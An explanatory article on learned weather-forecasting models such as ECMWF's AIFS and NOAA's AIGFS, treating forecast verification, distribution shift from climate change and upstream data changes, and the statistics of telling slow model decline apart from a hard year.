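# Weather forecasting as a testbed for AI deployed under gradual distribution shift

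## What is a learned weather model, and what can change after training?

A learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns in past weather. Its developers train it on decades of atmospheric records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours after a given moment. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point. A physics-based model instead solves equations of atmospheric motion and heat on a grid. Weather services have run physics-based models since the 1960s, and in the mid-2020s some began running learned models alongside them.

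A learned weather model is trained only on data from a past period, and the climate has kept warming since then. Many other learned systems have the same problem, because developers train them on old data and then use them while conditions slowly change. Weather forecasting is unusual because the outcome of every forecast is known within days, so forecasters can measure a decline in accuracy rather than guess at it.

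### Observations, analysis and reanalysis

A forecast starts from an estimate of what the atmosphere is doing now. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). Most come from around 90 satellite instruments that detect radiation, and the centre has to infer temperature and humidity from it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships measure these more directly but leave large gaps over oceans, deserts and the poles.

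To fill the gaps, ECMWF combines the observations with a short forecast from an earlier run, a procedure that meteorologists call data assimilation. A single temperature shows the principle. Suppose the short forecast gives a value T_f with error variance σ_f², and a thermometer gives T_o with error variance σ_o². The best combined estimate is

T_a = T_f + K (T_o − T_f), where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²).

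If the forecast is 10 °C, the thermometer reads 12 °C and both are equally reliable, the estimate is 11 °C. If the thermometer's error variance is three times the forecast's, the estimate is 10.5 °C. The real procedure combines forecasts and observations in this way for millions of linked quantities at once. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the current atmosphere and the starting point for the next forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how this cycle repeats, with a new short forecast used in the next analysis. An analysis therefore depends partly on the forecast model used to make it, especially where observations are few.

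Old analyses are hard to use as a historical record because the centre keeps improving its software, and each improvement can leave a jump in the archive. A reanalysis avoids these jumps by reprocessing the observations of past decades with one fixed system. ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, provides hourly data on the atmosphere from 1940 onward at a resolution of about 30 km. Most current learned weather models, including ECMWF's own, were trained on it, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026).

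### How a learned model is trained and run

ECMWF runs two forecasting systems, the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and the learned Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). One version of AIFS, AIFS Single, issues one forecast per run. Another, AIFS ENS, issues an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

The training of AIFS Single has two phases, which Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, set out in detail. Write s(t) for the state of the atmosphere at hour t: temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 pressure levels and at the surface, on a grid with a spacing of about a quarter of a degree. In the first phase the network f receives two states from ERA5, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second:

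ŝ(t+6) = f( s(t−6), s(t) ).

The training procedure compares this prediction with the ERA5 state for that hour, computes a weighted mean of the squared errors, and adjusts the network to reduce it. It repeats this for 260,000 steps on data from 1979 to 2022. Those 44 years contain only about 64,000 six-hour intervals, all from one period of climate history.

A forecast for tomorrow or next week needs many such steps in a row. Each prediction becomes an input to the next step, so that ŝ(t+12) = f( s(t), ŝ(t+6) ), and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. This means a network trained only on ERA5 states has to work from its own slightly wrong predictions. To address this, the developers add a second phase of training, in which they run the model on its own output, first for one step and eventually for twelve (72 hours), and train it to reduce the error over the whole sequence. For this phase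 they replace ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, because the model will start from operational analyses in daily use. Further training of this kind, on a smaller and usually more recent dataset, is called fine-tuning.

Training takes about three days in total on a supercomputer. The trained network produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Its weights stay fixed until ECMWF releases a new version.

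### Which models run in late 2026

ECMWF made AIFS Single operational in February 2025, meaning that it runs the model on a schedule and supports it as a regular product. AIFS ENS followed in June 2025. Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

The United States has a similar set. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System, AIGFS, in December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. Its developers fine-tuned it from Google DeepMind's learned model GraphCast, using a mixture of NOAA and ECMWF data. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIGFS runs four times a day, forecasts up to 16 days ahead and needs about 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based model. NOAA also operates a learned ensemble of 31 forecasts, AIGEFS,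 and a hybrid ensemble that combines those with 31 physics-based forecasts. An upgraded AIGFS, fine-tuned on four years of NOAA's own analyses, replaced the original on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

Most learned weather models are still research models, according to *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service.

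Physics-based systems are still needed. AIFS replaces only the forecast model and leaves observation and data assimilation unchanged (Pinnington, 2026, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*). Every AIFS forecast starts from an analysis produced by the IFS, and NOAA's AIGEFS takes its initial conditions from the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF also has a prototype, AI-DOP, that learns from observations alone and builds its starting point from the latest 30 hours of them. It runs every day in real time but is not an operational product.

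### Distribution shift

Let x be the model's input, here two successive states of the atmosphere, and let y be what it should predict, the state six hours later. The training data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which covers how often each kind of weather occurs and what follows it. When the model is in use at a later time t, the data come from P_t(x, y). Distribution shift means that P_t differs from P. For weather, it makes sense to let P_t cover a full year around t, since otherwise every July would count as a shift from the year-round training data.

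The model's expected error at time t is

R_t = E[ L( f(x), y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_t,

where L is whatever measure of error the forecasters choose. Training makes the error small under P and guarantees nothing about P_t. Nor does a shift have to do harm. If the model is accurate in the kinds of weather that have become more common, R_t may stay where it was or even fall.

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), and either can change. If only P(x) changes, some inputs become more or less frequent, but the same input still leads to the same outcome. Warmer seas are an example. In October 2026 the average sea surface temperature outside the polar regions was 20.95 °C, the highest for any October on record, so every October in the AIFS training years was cooler. A network may have had few training examples of air over very warm water, and its forecasts now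 depend on them more often.

A change in P(y|x) means that the same input leads to a different outcome. This can happen in the atmosphere even though the laws of physics stay the same, because x is never a complete description. For example, carbon dioxide slows the loss of heat to space. If two clear winter nights, decades apart, begin with identical temperatures, humidity and winds, the later one cools slightly less because the air contains more carbon dioxide. A model with no input for carbon dioxide receives the same x on both nights, but the correct forecast is different. Anything that affects the weather, varies over the years and is missing from the inputs can change P(y|x) in this way.

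Both factors can also change quickly. A large volcanic eruption can spread haze through the upper atmosphere within weeks, so the same morning conditions then lead to a cooler afternoon, which is an abrupt change in P(y|x). New analysis software can alter P(x) between one forecast and the next. When a change is abrupt, forecasters can compare errors before and after the date it happened. Gradual shift has no such date, and because it accumulates amid much larger variations, each month looks much like the last.

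### Three sources of shift for a weather model

The most obvious thing that can change after training is the climate, but it changes slowly. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) reports that human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025 and was increasing by 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C. That is less than 0.03 °C a year, whereas a cold front can lower the temperature in a town by several degrees in an hour.

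How far the climate has moved from the training data depends on the starting date. The training data of AIFS Single 1.1 stop at the end of 2022, and the present rate of warming gives about 0.11 °C between then and the end of 2026. But the first phase of training weights all years from 1979 to 2022 equally, and the middle of that period is the start of 2001. From there, the same rate would give about 0.7 °C, which is an upper limit because warming was slower in the earlier years. Fine-tuning on 2016 to 2022 brings the model closer to the present climate. These figures are global averages, and the Arctic and the continents warm faster than the oceans.

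Single years can differ widely from the trend. According to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), which reports figures from the EU's Copernicus climate service, October 2026 was 1.75 °C above pre-industrial levels, and the year as a whole is virtually certain to pass 1.5 °C, the second to do so after 2024. Part of that heat comes from an exceptionally strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and will fade. The October figure is almost 0.4 °C above the human-induced level for 2025, a difference equal to more than a decade of warming at the current rate. If a learned model did badly in late 2026, the cause might be El Niño, the trend or both.

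Upstream change, a change in the data or software that feeds the model, can do more damage in a day than climate change does in years. Soon after AIFS Single became operational, ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which altered the soil moisture in the analysis. Although the weather itself had not changed, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Pinnington explains that the model had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rainfall, which the new inputs exposed. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) again found that a new IFS version harmed the existing AIFS models. This time they found the problem before the switch and retrained the models to prepare for it. NOAA may face the same task, since in April 2026 it proposed a new version of its own physics-based model and analysis system (National Weather Service, *Soliciting Public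 Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade*, 2026).

The third source is the record that forecasters use as truth. ECMWF has begun to produce ERA6, which will supersede ERA5, and expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, compares the two records for Storm Egon, which crossed the Channel in January 2017. The strongest gust was 32.7 metres per second in ERA5 and 38.7 in ERA6, while instruments measured 40.6. A forecast of 35 would have been too strong when scored against ERA5 and too weak against ERA6. In the notation above, y has changed although the storm has not. An upgrade of the operational analysis can also change y, because ECMWF scores its forecasts against that analysis. ECMWF also starts its forecasts from it, so one upgrade can change both the model's input and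 y on the same day.

### Why weather makes a good testbed

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, whereas a bank that predicts which borrowers will default may wait years to find out and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. AIGFS alone starts almost 1,500 forecasts a year, and each can be fully checked within 16 days, whether or not anyone acted on it. In June 2026, the National Weather Service added NOAA's learned models to its regular verification system, which scores forecasts against what happened, according to its *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026). The archives are long. ERA5 goes back to 1940, and ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes a shared collection of ensemble forecasts from the world's main centres that has run for twenty years. Learned models can also be compared with a physics-based model, which did not learn its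 equations from ERA5, on the same days. If both do badly in the same month, the month was probably hard to predict, but if only the learned model does, the problem is more likely in that model. The comparison is not perfectly independent, because AIFS and the IFS start from the same analysis, and an error there makes both forecasts worse.

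## How are forecasts checked against the weather that followed?

Forecasters check a forecast by measuring how much it differed from the weather that followed. They call this verification. Weather services do it every day. They largely follow rules from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, so that centres in different countries can compare their results.

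### From forecast to score

For example, an AIFS forecast might start from the analysis for midnight on a Monday and predict the air temperature two metres above the ground at midnight on Friday, at a grid point near a weather station in a valley. The lead time is 96 hours, and midnight on Friday is the valid time, the moment the prediction is for. ECMWF issues and archives the forecast on Monday, before anyone knows the outcome.

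On Friday the station takes its reading and sends it out over an international network. ECMWF checks the reading before using it, and software does much of the checking. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) explains that the centre compares each observation with the latest short forecast for the same place and time. That forecast has not yet used the observation, so a large difference between the two can reveal a faulty instrument.

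The next step is to match the two values. The grid point and the station may be at different heights, and air is usually colder higher up. WMO's *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (2023) requires centres to take the grid point nearest the station and to adjust the temperature by 0.0065 K per metre of height difference. Suppose the forecast is 4.0 °C at a grid point 800 metres above sea level, and the station is at 600 metres. The adjustment raises the forecast by 1.3 K to 5.3 °C. If the thermometer read 4.1 °C, the error is +1.2 K.

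A single forecast error is weak evidence about a model, so the centre pools errors by month, lead time and place. For surface weather, WMO rules require a separate monthly score for every station that reported at least 90% of the time. Each centre sends its scores to a lead centre, which publishes them.

The outcome is known within hours of the time a forecast is for, so a one-day forecast can be scored the next day. For the upper air, the WMO rules call for scores from two runs a day at ten daily lead times. That makes 2 × 10 × 365 = 7,300 pairs of global maps a year for each variable, one map for the forecast and one for the outcome. The standard grid has 29,040 points, so a year yields about 212 million single-number comparisons per variable. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) notes that AIFS runs four times a day out to 15 days, which makes 21,900 pairs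 a year at one map per day of lead time.

These numbers overstate the evidence, because forecasts that start twelve hours apart cover nearly the same weather. WMO suggests a block bootstrap to allow for this. The analyst cuts the year into three-day blocks, draws blocks at random (the same one may come up twice) until they fill a year, and recalculates the score. The analyst repeats this many times, and the range that holds the middle 90% of the results shows how much the score could vary by chance. A year contains only about 122 such blocks, so a small difference between two models can be hard to establish even with millions of comparisons.

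### What the scores measure

Let f_i be the forecast and o_i the outcome in case i, with N cases in all. The two simplest scores are

Bias = (1/N) Σ (f_i − o_i)

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (f_i − o_i)² ].

For a map, the centre weights each point by the area it represents, because points on a latitude–longitude grid crowd together near the poles.

Bias is the average signed error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Temperature forecasts that are too warm on average have a positive bias. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. It measures the typical size of the errors and gives large ones extra weight. Four errors of +3, +1, +1 and −1 K have a bias of 1 K and an RMSE of √3, or about 1.7 K. RMSE² equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, here 3 = 1 + 2. Forecasters can subtract a steady bias from future forecasts, but this does not remove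 the scatter that the variance measures.

The anomaly correlation measures whether a forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. Its starting point is the anomaly, the departure from the normal value for that place and date. Without that step, a temperature forecast would look good merely for being warmer in Spain than in Norway. Write f′ and o′ for the forecast and observed anomalies, after subtracting the average anomaly of the area from each. Then

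ACC = Σ f′o′ / √( Σ f′² × Σ o′² ).

A value of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A forecast that predicted every anomaly at half its true size would still score 1, so centres also report RMSE.

Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that five-day temperature forecasts had an RMSE of 2.74 K and an anomaly correlation of 0.88 in the US Midwest, compared with 4.74 K and 0.76 in Siberia. The RMSE was about 70% larger in Siberia, but temperatures there vary only about 20% more, so the more variable climate explains only part of the difference.

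An ensemble needs a score for a whole range of possibilities. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower, and let H(x) be 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upward. Then

CRPS = ∫ [ F(x) − H(x) ]² dx.

The CRPS is in the units of the variable, and lower is better. Suppose an ensemble has two members, 10 °C and 14 °C, and the outcome is 12 °C. Between 10 and 14 °C, F is 0.5 and H is either 0 or 1, so they differ by 0.5 throughout. Squaring that difference gives 0.25, and multiplying by the width of 4 K gives a CRPS of 1 K. A single forecast of 10 °C would have a CRPS of 2 K, which is its absolute error.

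To judge whether an error is large, forecasters compare it with that of a reference forecast. The skill score for squared errors is

SS = 1 − RMSE² / RMSE_ref².

If a model has an RMSE of 1.8 K and the reference forecast has one of 2.0 K, the skill score based on mean squared error is 1 − 3.24/4.00 = 0.19. A score of zero means the model is no better than the reference, and a negative score means it is worse. The same model is 19% better by mean squared error but 10% better by RMSE, so a percentage improvement means little unless the score is named. The reference can be the normal climate, persistence (which assumes that today's weather will continue), or a frozen reference, which is a forecast system left unchanged for years.

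### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces q. One way to score the announcement is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If p is right, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. With a 30% chance of rain, announcing 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Announcing 50% gives 0.25, and announcing 0% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

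Plain absolute error is not a proper score for probabilities. If the forecast probability is p and the true probability is q, the expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When the true chance of rain is 30%, this is 0.42 for a forecast of 30% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%. A forecaster trying to minimize absolute error would therefore forecast 0% whenever the chance of rain was below one half, and people who needed to prepare for a 30% risk would get no warning.

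CRPS is proper because it adds up the squared score over every possible threshold. If G(x) is the true probability of an outcome of x or lower, then

expected CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

The forecaster controls only the first integral, which is zero when F = G.

*Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) points out that the measures used to verify forecasts now also shape how learned models are trained. AIFS Single, for example, trains on squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 20 metres per second to one and calm to the other. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns otherwise, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 at both towns has a mean squared error of 100, although that outcome cannot occur.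 A lower RMSE can therefore come partly from smoother forecasts, and an average score can hide poor forecasts of record-breaking events.

### Choosing the truth

All these scores need a value for the outcome, but nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. A centre can use its own analysis, another centre's analysis or instrument readings as that value, and the choice can change which model scores best.

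A centre's own analysis covers the whole globe, and WMO rules require centres to score upper-air forecasts against both this analysis and weather balloon measurements. However, an analysis is partly model output, so it can share the model's errors. Suppose the air over a patch of ocean is 10 °C, but the model tends to make it 2 K too warm. The short forecast gives 12 °C and a ship reports 10 °C. If the ship's report has a weight of 0.25, the analysis is 12 + 0.25 × (10 − 12) = 11.5 °C. A four-day forecast of 12 °C from the same model is wrong by 2 K, but its error against the analysis is only 0.5 K. Without the ship's report, the analysis would also be 12 °C and the measured error would be zero.

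In general, if e_f is the error of the forecast and e_a the error of the analysis, the mean squared difference between them is

E[(e_f − e_a)²] = E[e_f²] + E[e_a²] − 2E[e_f e_a].

The last term reduces the score when the forecast and the analysis share an error. This can also happen with a learned model: if its training analyses are too warm over that patch of ocean, it learns to forecast temperatures that are too high there. Scoring AIFS and the IFS against the same ECMWF analysis tests them on similar terms, but it can hide an error they share.

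*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that smoother analyses and forecasts can lower the RMSE in the tropics. ECMWF did not lead in two-day forecasts of tropical wind about 1.5 km above the surface when each centre's forecasts were checked against its own analysis, but it had the smallest overall error when they were checked against balloon observations.

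The same problem affects the CRPS. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on a learned system for producing analyses, warns that the CRPS is no longer proper when two forecasts are scored against different truths. The second integral in the expected CRPS depends only on the outcomes, and it is smaller for a blurred analysis because the extremes are milder. The paper finds that this can add a day of apparent accuracy, usually to the learned model.

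Using one centre's analysis for every model avoids that mismatch but favours some models. At lead time zero, a forecast matches its own centre's analysis exactly but differs from other centres' analyses. Most learned models also trained on ERA5, the most common shared choice. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) acknowledges that this could be unfair to physics-based models and therefore repeats its tests with ECMWF's operational analysis. This is a useful check, although AIFS also trained on operational analyses. Some analyses also include observations from several hours after their nominal time, so a forecast that starts from one already has some information about the period it predicts. According to *HealDA*, differences of this kind can shift error curves by 12 hours or more.

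Station readings do not come from a forecast model, but a thermometer measures one spot, whereas a grid value represents an area many kilometres across. Haiden scored the same temperature forecasts at the same stations against the readings, the analysis, and the forecast's own starting values. Most of the error against the readings came from the mismatch between point and area at short lead times, and from grid-scale forecast errors at longer ones.

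This mismatch makes real differences between models look smaller in percentage terms. Suppose one model's mean squared error is 1.0 and another's is 0.8, an improvement of 20%. If the mismatch adds 1.0 to both, the scores become 2.0 and 1.8, and the improvement shrinks to 10%. This may help explain a result in *AICON* (2026), which describes a learned model that starts from the analysis of ICON, the physics-based model of Germany's weather service. AICON's improvement over ICON was much larger when measured against ICON's own analysis than against observations. Scoring against the analysis may have favored the learned model, but extra error in the comparison with observations would have the same effect. The paper notes one source of such error, the need to interpolate from the model's levels to the heights of the observations.

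Stations also cover the world unevenly, with few at sea or near the poles. The quality checks on observations can also depend on the model. Haiden and colleagues discard a station temperature that differs from the model forecast by 25 K or more. For balloon data, the WMO recommends leaving out values that the centre's analysis rejected. Both checks remove faulty readings, but they could also remove a correct reading on a day when the model was badly wrong.

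Analyses and observations each have their own faults, so a good result against both is stronger evidence than a good result against one. ECMWF's public *Scorecard* for version 2 of AIFS Single uses both. It compares the new version with version 1.1 on two runs a day from January to March 2026 and marks the differences that are significant at the 95% level.

### How centres report the scores

In 2011, WMO's member countries approved ECMWF as the lead centre for verifying single forecasts, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) does the same for ensembles, according to its *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024). Each forecasting centre calculates its own scores, and ECMWF publishes the comparison while also competing in it. The WMO rules limit centres' ability to make choices that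 favour their own forecasts by setting the variables, regions, grid, climate normals and list of balloon stations. Each centre can choose its surface stations, but scores are published for every station, so users can restrict a comparison to the stations that all centres included.

ECMWF has also agreed a set of headline scores with its member states. One is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the large-scale flow, about 5.5 km above the ground, falls below 80%. Another is the share of five-day ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5 K. Outside the tropics, this share fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years, according to Haiden and colleagues. ECMWF publishes verification charts on its website and presents an annual report to its Technical Advisory Committee, on which the member states sit.

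ECMWF also runs a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, for forecasts several weeks ahead. Teams submit a forecast every week, before the weather happens, and the contest website displays their scores live. The first competitive year attracted 42 teams, according to an ECMWF press release (2026).

### What the scores show for learned models

The annual report of September 2025 was the first to include learned models. Haiden and colleagues put the learned models' lead over the IFS at about a third of a forecast day for the upper air in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. A learned five-day forecast was about as accurate as an IFS forecast for four days and sixteen hours. AIFS Single and GraphCast performed almost equally well, while Pangu, an older learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, had fallen slightly behind the IFS. For tropical cyclones, AIFS was about half a day ahead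 in predicting position, but its storms were too weak.

Later results are similar. *Forecast performance 2025*, a spring 2026 newsletter article by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS errors in the medium range were typically 5 to 15% lower than those of the IFS, and that rain forecasts gained half a day to a day of lead time. In June 2026 Haiden reported 10 to 15% more skill for temperature near the ground. The IFS had improved by about 1% a year on that measure, so the step to AIFS equalled a decade or more of earlier progress. The temperature gains also appear when forecasts are checked against station readings, so they are not merely a product of ECMWF's own analysis. However, AIFS did worse than the IFS in mountainous areas, perhaps partly because of its coarser grid.

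The annual report notes that the lead of learned models over physics-based ones tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain them on newer analyses. The lead can shrink even if the learned models don't get worse, because ECMWF keeps improving the IFS. But the advisory committee, whose assessment Haiden and Chevallier reproduce, noted a small decrease in the skill of AIFS and several other learned models over the 12 months before October 2025.

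The weather may have been harder to predict in that period. In the northern hemisphere, the error of a persistence forecast rose, which means the weather changed more from one week to the next. The IFS still had its lowest error so far for six-day forecasts there, but it had received a major upgrade in November 2024, which also changed the analysis from which the learned models start. The fall in skill could therefore reflect a difficult year, the change in the analysis or ageing of the models, and the raw scores are not enough to separate these causes.

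## How can slow decline be told from a hard year?

A hard year can make a sound model look worse, and an easy year can hide a real decline. ECMWF faced this problem long before it had machine-learning models. At the end of 2009, the anomaly correlation of its main physics-based forecast stopped rising for more than three years, although each new version of the system had done better than the last in pre-release tests.

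Thorpe (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, traced most of this pause to the weather. The anomaly correlation depends on how unusual the weather is as well as on how large the errors are. If A is the typical size of the anomalies, and the forecast anomalies are about as large as the real ones, then

ACC ≈ 1 − RMSE² / (2A²).

For six-day forecasts of the large-scale flow, typical values at the time were an RMSE of 53 metres and an A of 94 metres, which give a correlation of 0.84. If A rises to 100 metres and the errors stay the same, the correlation rises to 0.86. Between mid-2009 and mid-2011 the northern hemisphere had unusually large and persistent anomalies, so the pause began from an exceptionally high score. When the anomalies shrank again, the score fell by about as much as the better software had raised it, though the RMSE mostly kept falling.

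ERA-Interim, the reanalysis before ERA5, still used forecasting software from 2006–07, so ECMWF could check this explanation against its forecasts. Those forecasts also scored unusually well from 2009 to 2011 and then dropped back. The operational forecast's lead over them grew during the pause, so the operational forecast was still improving.

### A forecast system that stays the same

ECMWF now makes this comparison routinely with ERA5, which runs on a version of the IFS that ECMWF used for its daily forecasts until November 2016. ECMWF starts forecasts from the ERA5 analyses and scores them alongside its operational forecasts. Because the ERA5 software is frozen, a change in the errors of these forecasts from one year to the next is usually due to the weather.

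ECMWF tracks the operational system's advantage over the reference. If a model's error is 1.8 K and the reference's is 2.0 K, the model is 10% better. A hard year that raises both errors by a tenth leaves that advantage at 10%. If the model has also decayed, raising its error by a further 2%, the advantage falls to about 8%.

This works only if both systems make large errors on the same days. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach tested this on five-day temperature forecasts outside the tropics in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*. ERA5 accounted for 88% of the day-to-day variance in the operational error, compared with 80% for ERA-Interim. The unexplained 12% corresponds to a standard deviation about 35% as large as the original. However, both systems in that test were versions of the IFS. A learned model may make large errors on different days, and the reference would then remove less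 of the variation.

The curve that ECMWF published with its 2025 evaluation shows the advantage of the IFS over ERA5 since 2009, as a 12-month running mean for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. It rises steadily for wind, temperature, pressure and the large-scale flow, and jumps after the upgrade of November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier call the jump the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The running mean removes seasonal variation but also delays the signal, so six months after a sudden decline, the curve would show only half of it.

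ERA5 has also helped explain particular changes. The accuracy of ECMWF's rain forecasts began to fall in 2022, but so did the accuracy of the ERA5 forecasts, so the annual report by Haiden and colleagues attributes the drop to the weather. In the latest tropical cyclone season, ECMWF's three-day position error reached a record low of just under 150 km. Its lead over ERA5 had barely changed for several years, which suggests the record was partly due to an easier season. The same comparison could help explain the small fall in AIFS skill before October 2025, by showing whether the ERA5 forecasts lost as much accuracy in those months.

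### What the reference cannot correct for

A frozen reference keeps the same software, but the observations it receives change. According to Thorpe, the anomaly correlation of the ERA-Interim forecasts rose by about 1.5% per decade from 2001, most likely because the observing network improved. The operational forecast gained about 7.5% per decade. If better observations help both systems equally, the comparison is unaffected, but old software cannot use data from some newer instruments. A new satellite might therefore improve the operational analysis, from which AIFS starts, without improving ERA5. AIFS would then seem to gain on the reference, and that gain could hide a decline in the model. Starting a second copy of AIFS from the ERA5 analyses would partly solve this problem, and would take little computing time because a forecast runs in minutes.

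A warmer climate might also make both systems worse by the same amount, in which case the difference between them would not change.

A reference also becomes less useful as it ages. By the time ECMWF replaced ERA-Interim, the reference had a grid spacing of 80 km while the operational model had one of 9 km, and the two responded to difficult weather in increasingly different ways. ERA5 will probably become less useful too. Its successor, ERA6, uses a much newer version of the IFS, according to ECMWF (2026). Changing the reference creates a break in the record unless forecasters run the old and new references over the same years. Thorpe recommends having at least a decade of past forecasts from any fixed system.

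Finally, the choice of score can hide a decline. For single forecasts, the annual report compares the IFS with ERA5 by the standard deviation of the errors, which leaves out bias. If a model became 0.3 K too cold everywhere, this score would not change.

### Why RMSE is a weak alarm

RMSE includes bias but barely responds to a small one, because the bias is squared before it is added to the variance. If an unbiased temperature forecast whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 K develops a bias of 0.3 K, its RMSE rises by only 1%, from 2.00 K to √(0.3² + 2²), or about 2.02 K. Yet a steady error of 0.3 K is about as large as a decade of global warming. Forecast error ordinarily varies by far more than 1%. In *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015), the error of five-day forecasts of the large-scale flow ranged from about 20 metres on some summer days to 65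 metres in winter.

The average signed error is a much more sensitive measure. Over n independent days, the average has a standard error of s/√n. Suppose forecasters know that the bias used to be zero, and raise an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real bias b, they need b to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

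n = (2.80 s / b)².

With s = 2 K and b = 0.3 K, that takes about 350 days. Detecting the same change in the squared errors would take about 31,000 days, or 85 years, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

The forecaster can detect the bias sooner by subtracting the reference's error from the model's error each day, which removes the error they share. If this pairing halves the standard deviation to 1 K, detecting the bias takes about 87 days. Halving it requires a correlation of about 0.88 between the two sets of errors, assuming both have the same variance.

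These times are for a bias that appears all at once. A bias that grows by 0.03 K a year, roughly the current rate of global warming, would take about ten and a half years to detect by fitting a straight line to the daily errors, or six and a half with pairing. Weather services can detect a bias sooner by pooling errors from many places. If ten regions had independent errors and shared the same bias, the 350 days would shrink to 35. But forecast errors are often correlated over 1,000 km or more, so thousands of grid points may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence.

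### When bad days come in runs

The calculation above also assumes that each day's error is independent of the last, but weather patterns persist. Geer scored 1,885 forecasts from January 2011 to July 2013 and found a correlation of 0.6 between the errors of forecasts started a day apart. For the difference in error between two versions of the model, the correlation was only 0.07.

If each day depends mainly on the one before, with correlation ρ, the number of days needed grows by a factor of about

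(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.6 the factor is 4, so 350 days become 1,400, or almost four years. For ρ = 0.07 it is 1.15, so 87 days become 100. These figures are only a guide, because Geer's correlations are for the size of errors across a hemisphere, not for signed temperature errors. The two versions also differed by only one satellite instrument. A learned model and a physics-based reference are less alike, so their differences would probably be more correlated from day to day.

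Geer also measured how much two equally good systems can differ by chance. One experiment changed only the order in which the computer added certain numbers, creating tiny rounding differences that grew until the forecasts visibly diverged. Over 31 separate months, the altered copy's average five-day error ranged from 0.4 metres below the original's to 0.7 metres above it. A 0.7-metre difference is about 2%, roughly what ECMWF gains in a year of development. In another experiment, Geer removed a useful satellite instrument, which raised the error by 0.18 metres over the whole period. In 9 of the 31 months, however, removing it seemed to make no difference or even to help.

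The block bootstrap, which WMO suggests for annual scores, allows for runs of similar days. An ordinary bootstrap draws single days at random, which breaks up the runs. Gilleland points out in *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference. Part i* that this makes it unsuitable for comparing two forecasts. Suppose 350 daily errors with a standard deviation of 2 K come in runs of five almost identical days. The ordinary bootstrap gives the average a standard error of 2/√350, or 0.11 K. But there are effectively only 70 independent values, so the correct figure is 2/√70, or 0.24 K. Drawing blocks of consecutive days keeps most of the runs together and gives a more realistic standard error.

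The blocks have to be longer than a typical run but short enough to leave plenty of them. Geer used blocks of four forecasts, covering two days, for the differences between model versions. Raw errors can stay high or low for a week or more, so they need longer blocks. In an economic example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026), allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the confidence interval. The paper's simulations show that the method still understates the uncertainty when the dependence is strong.

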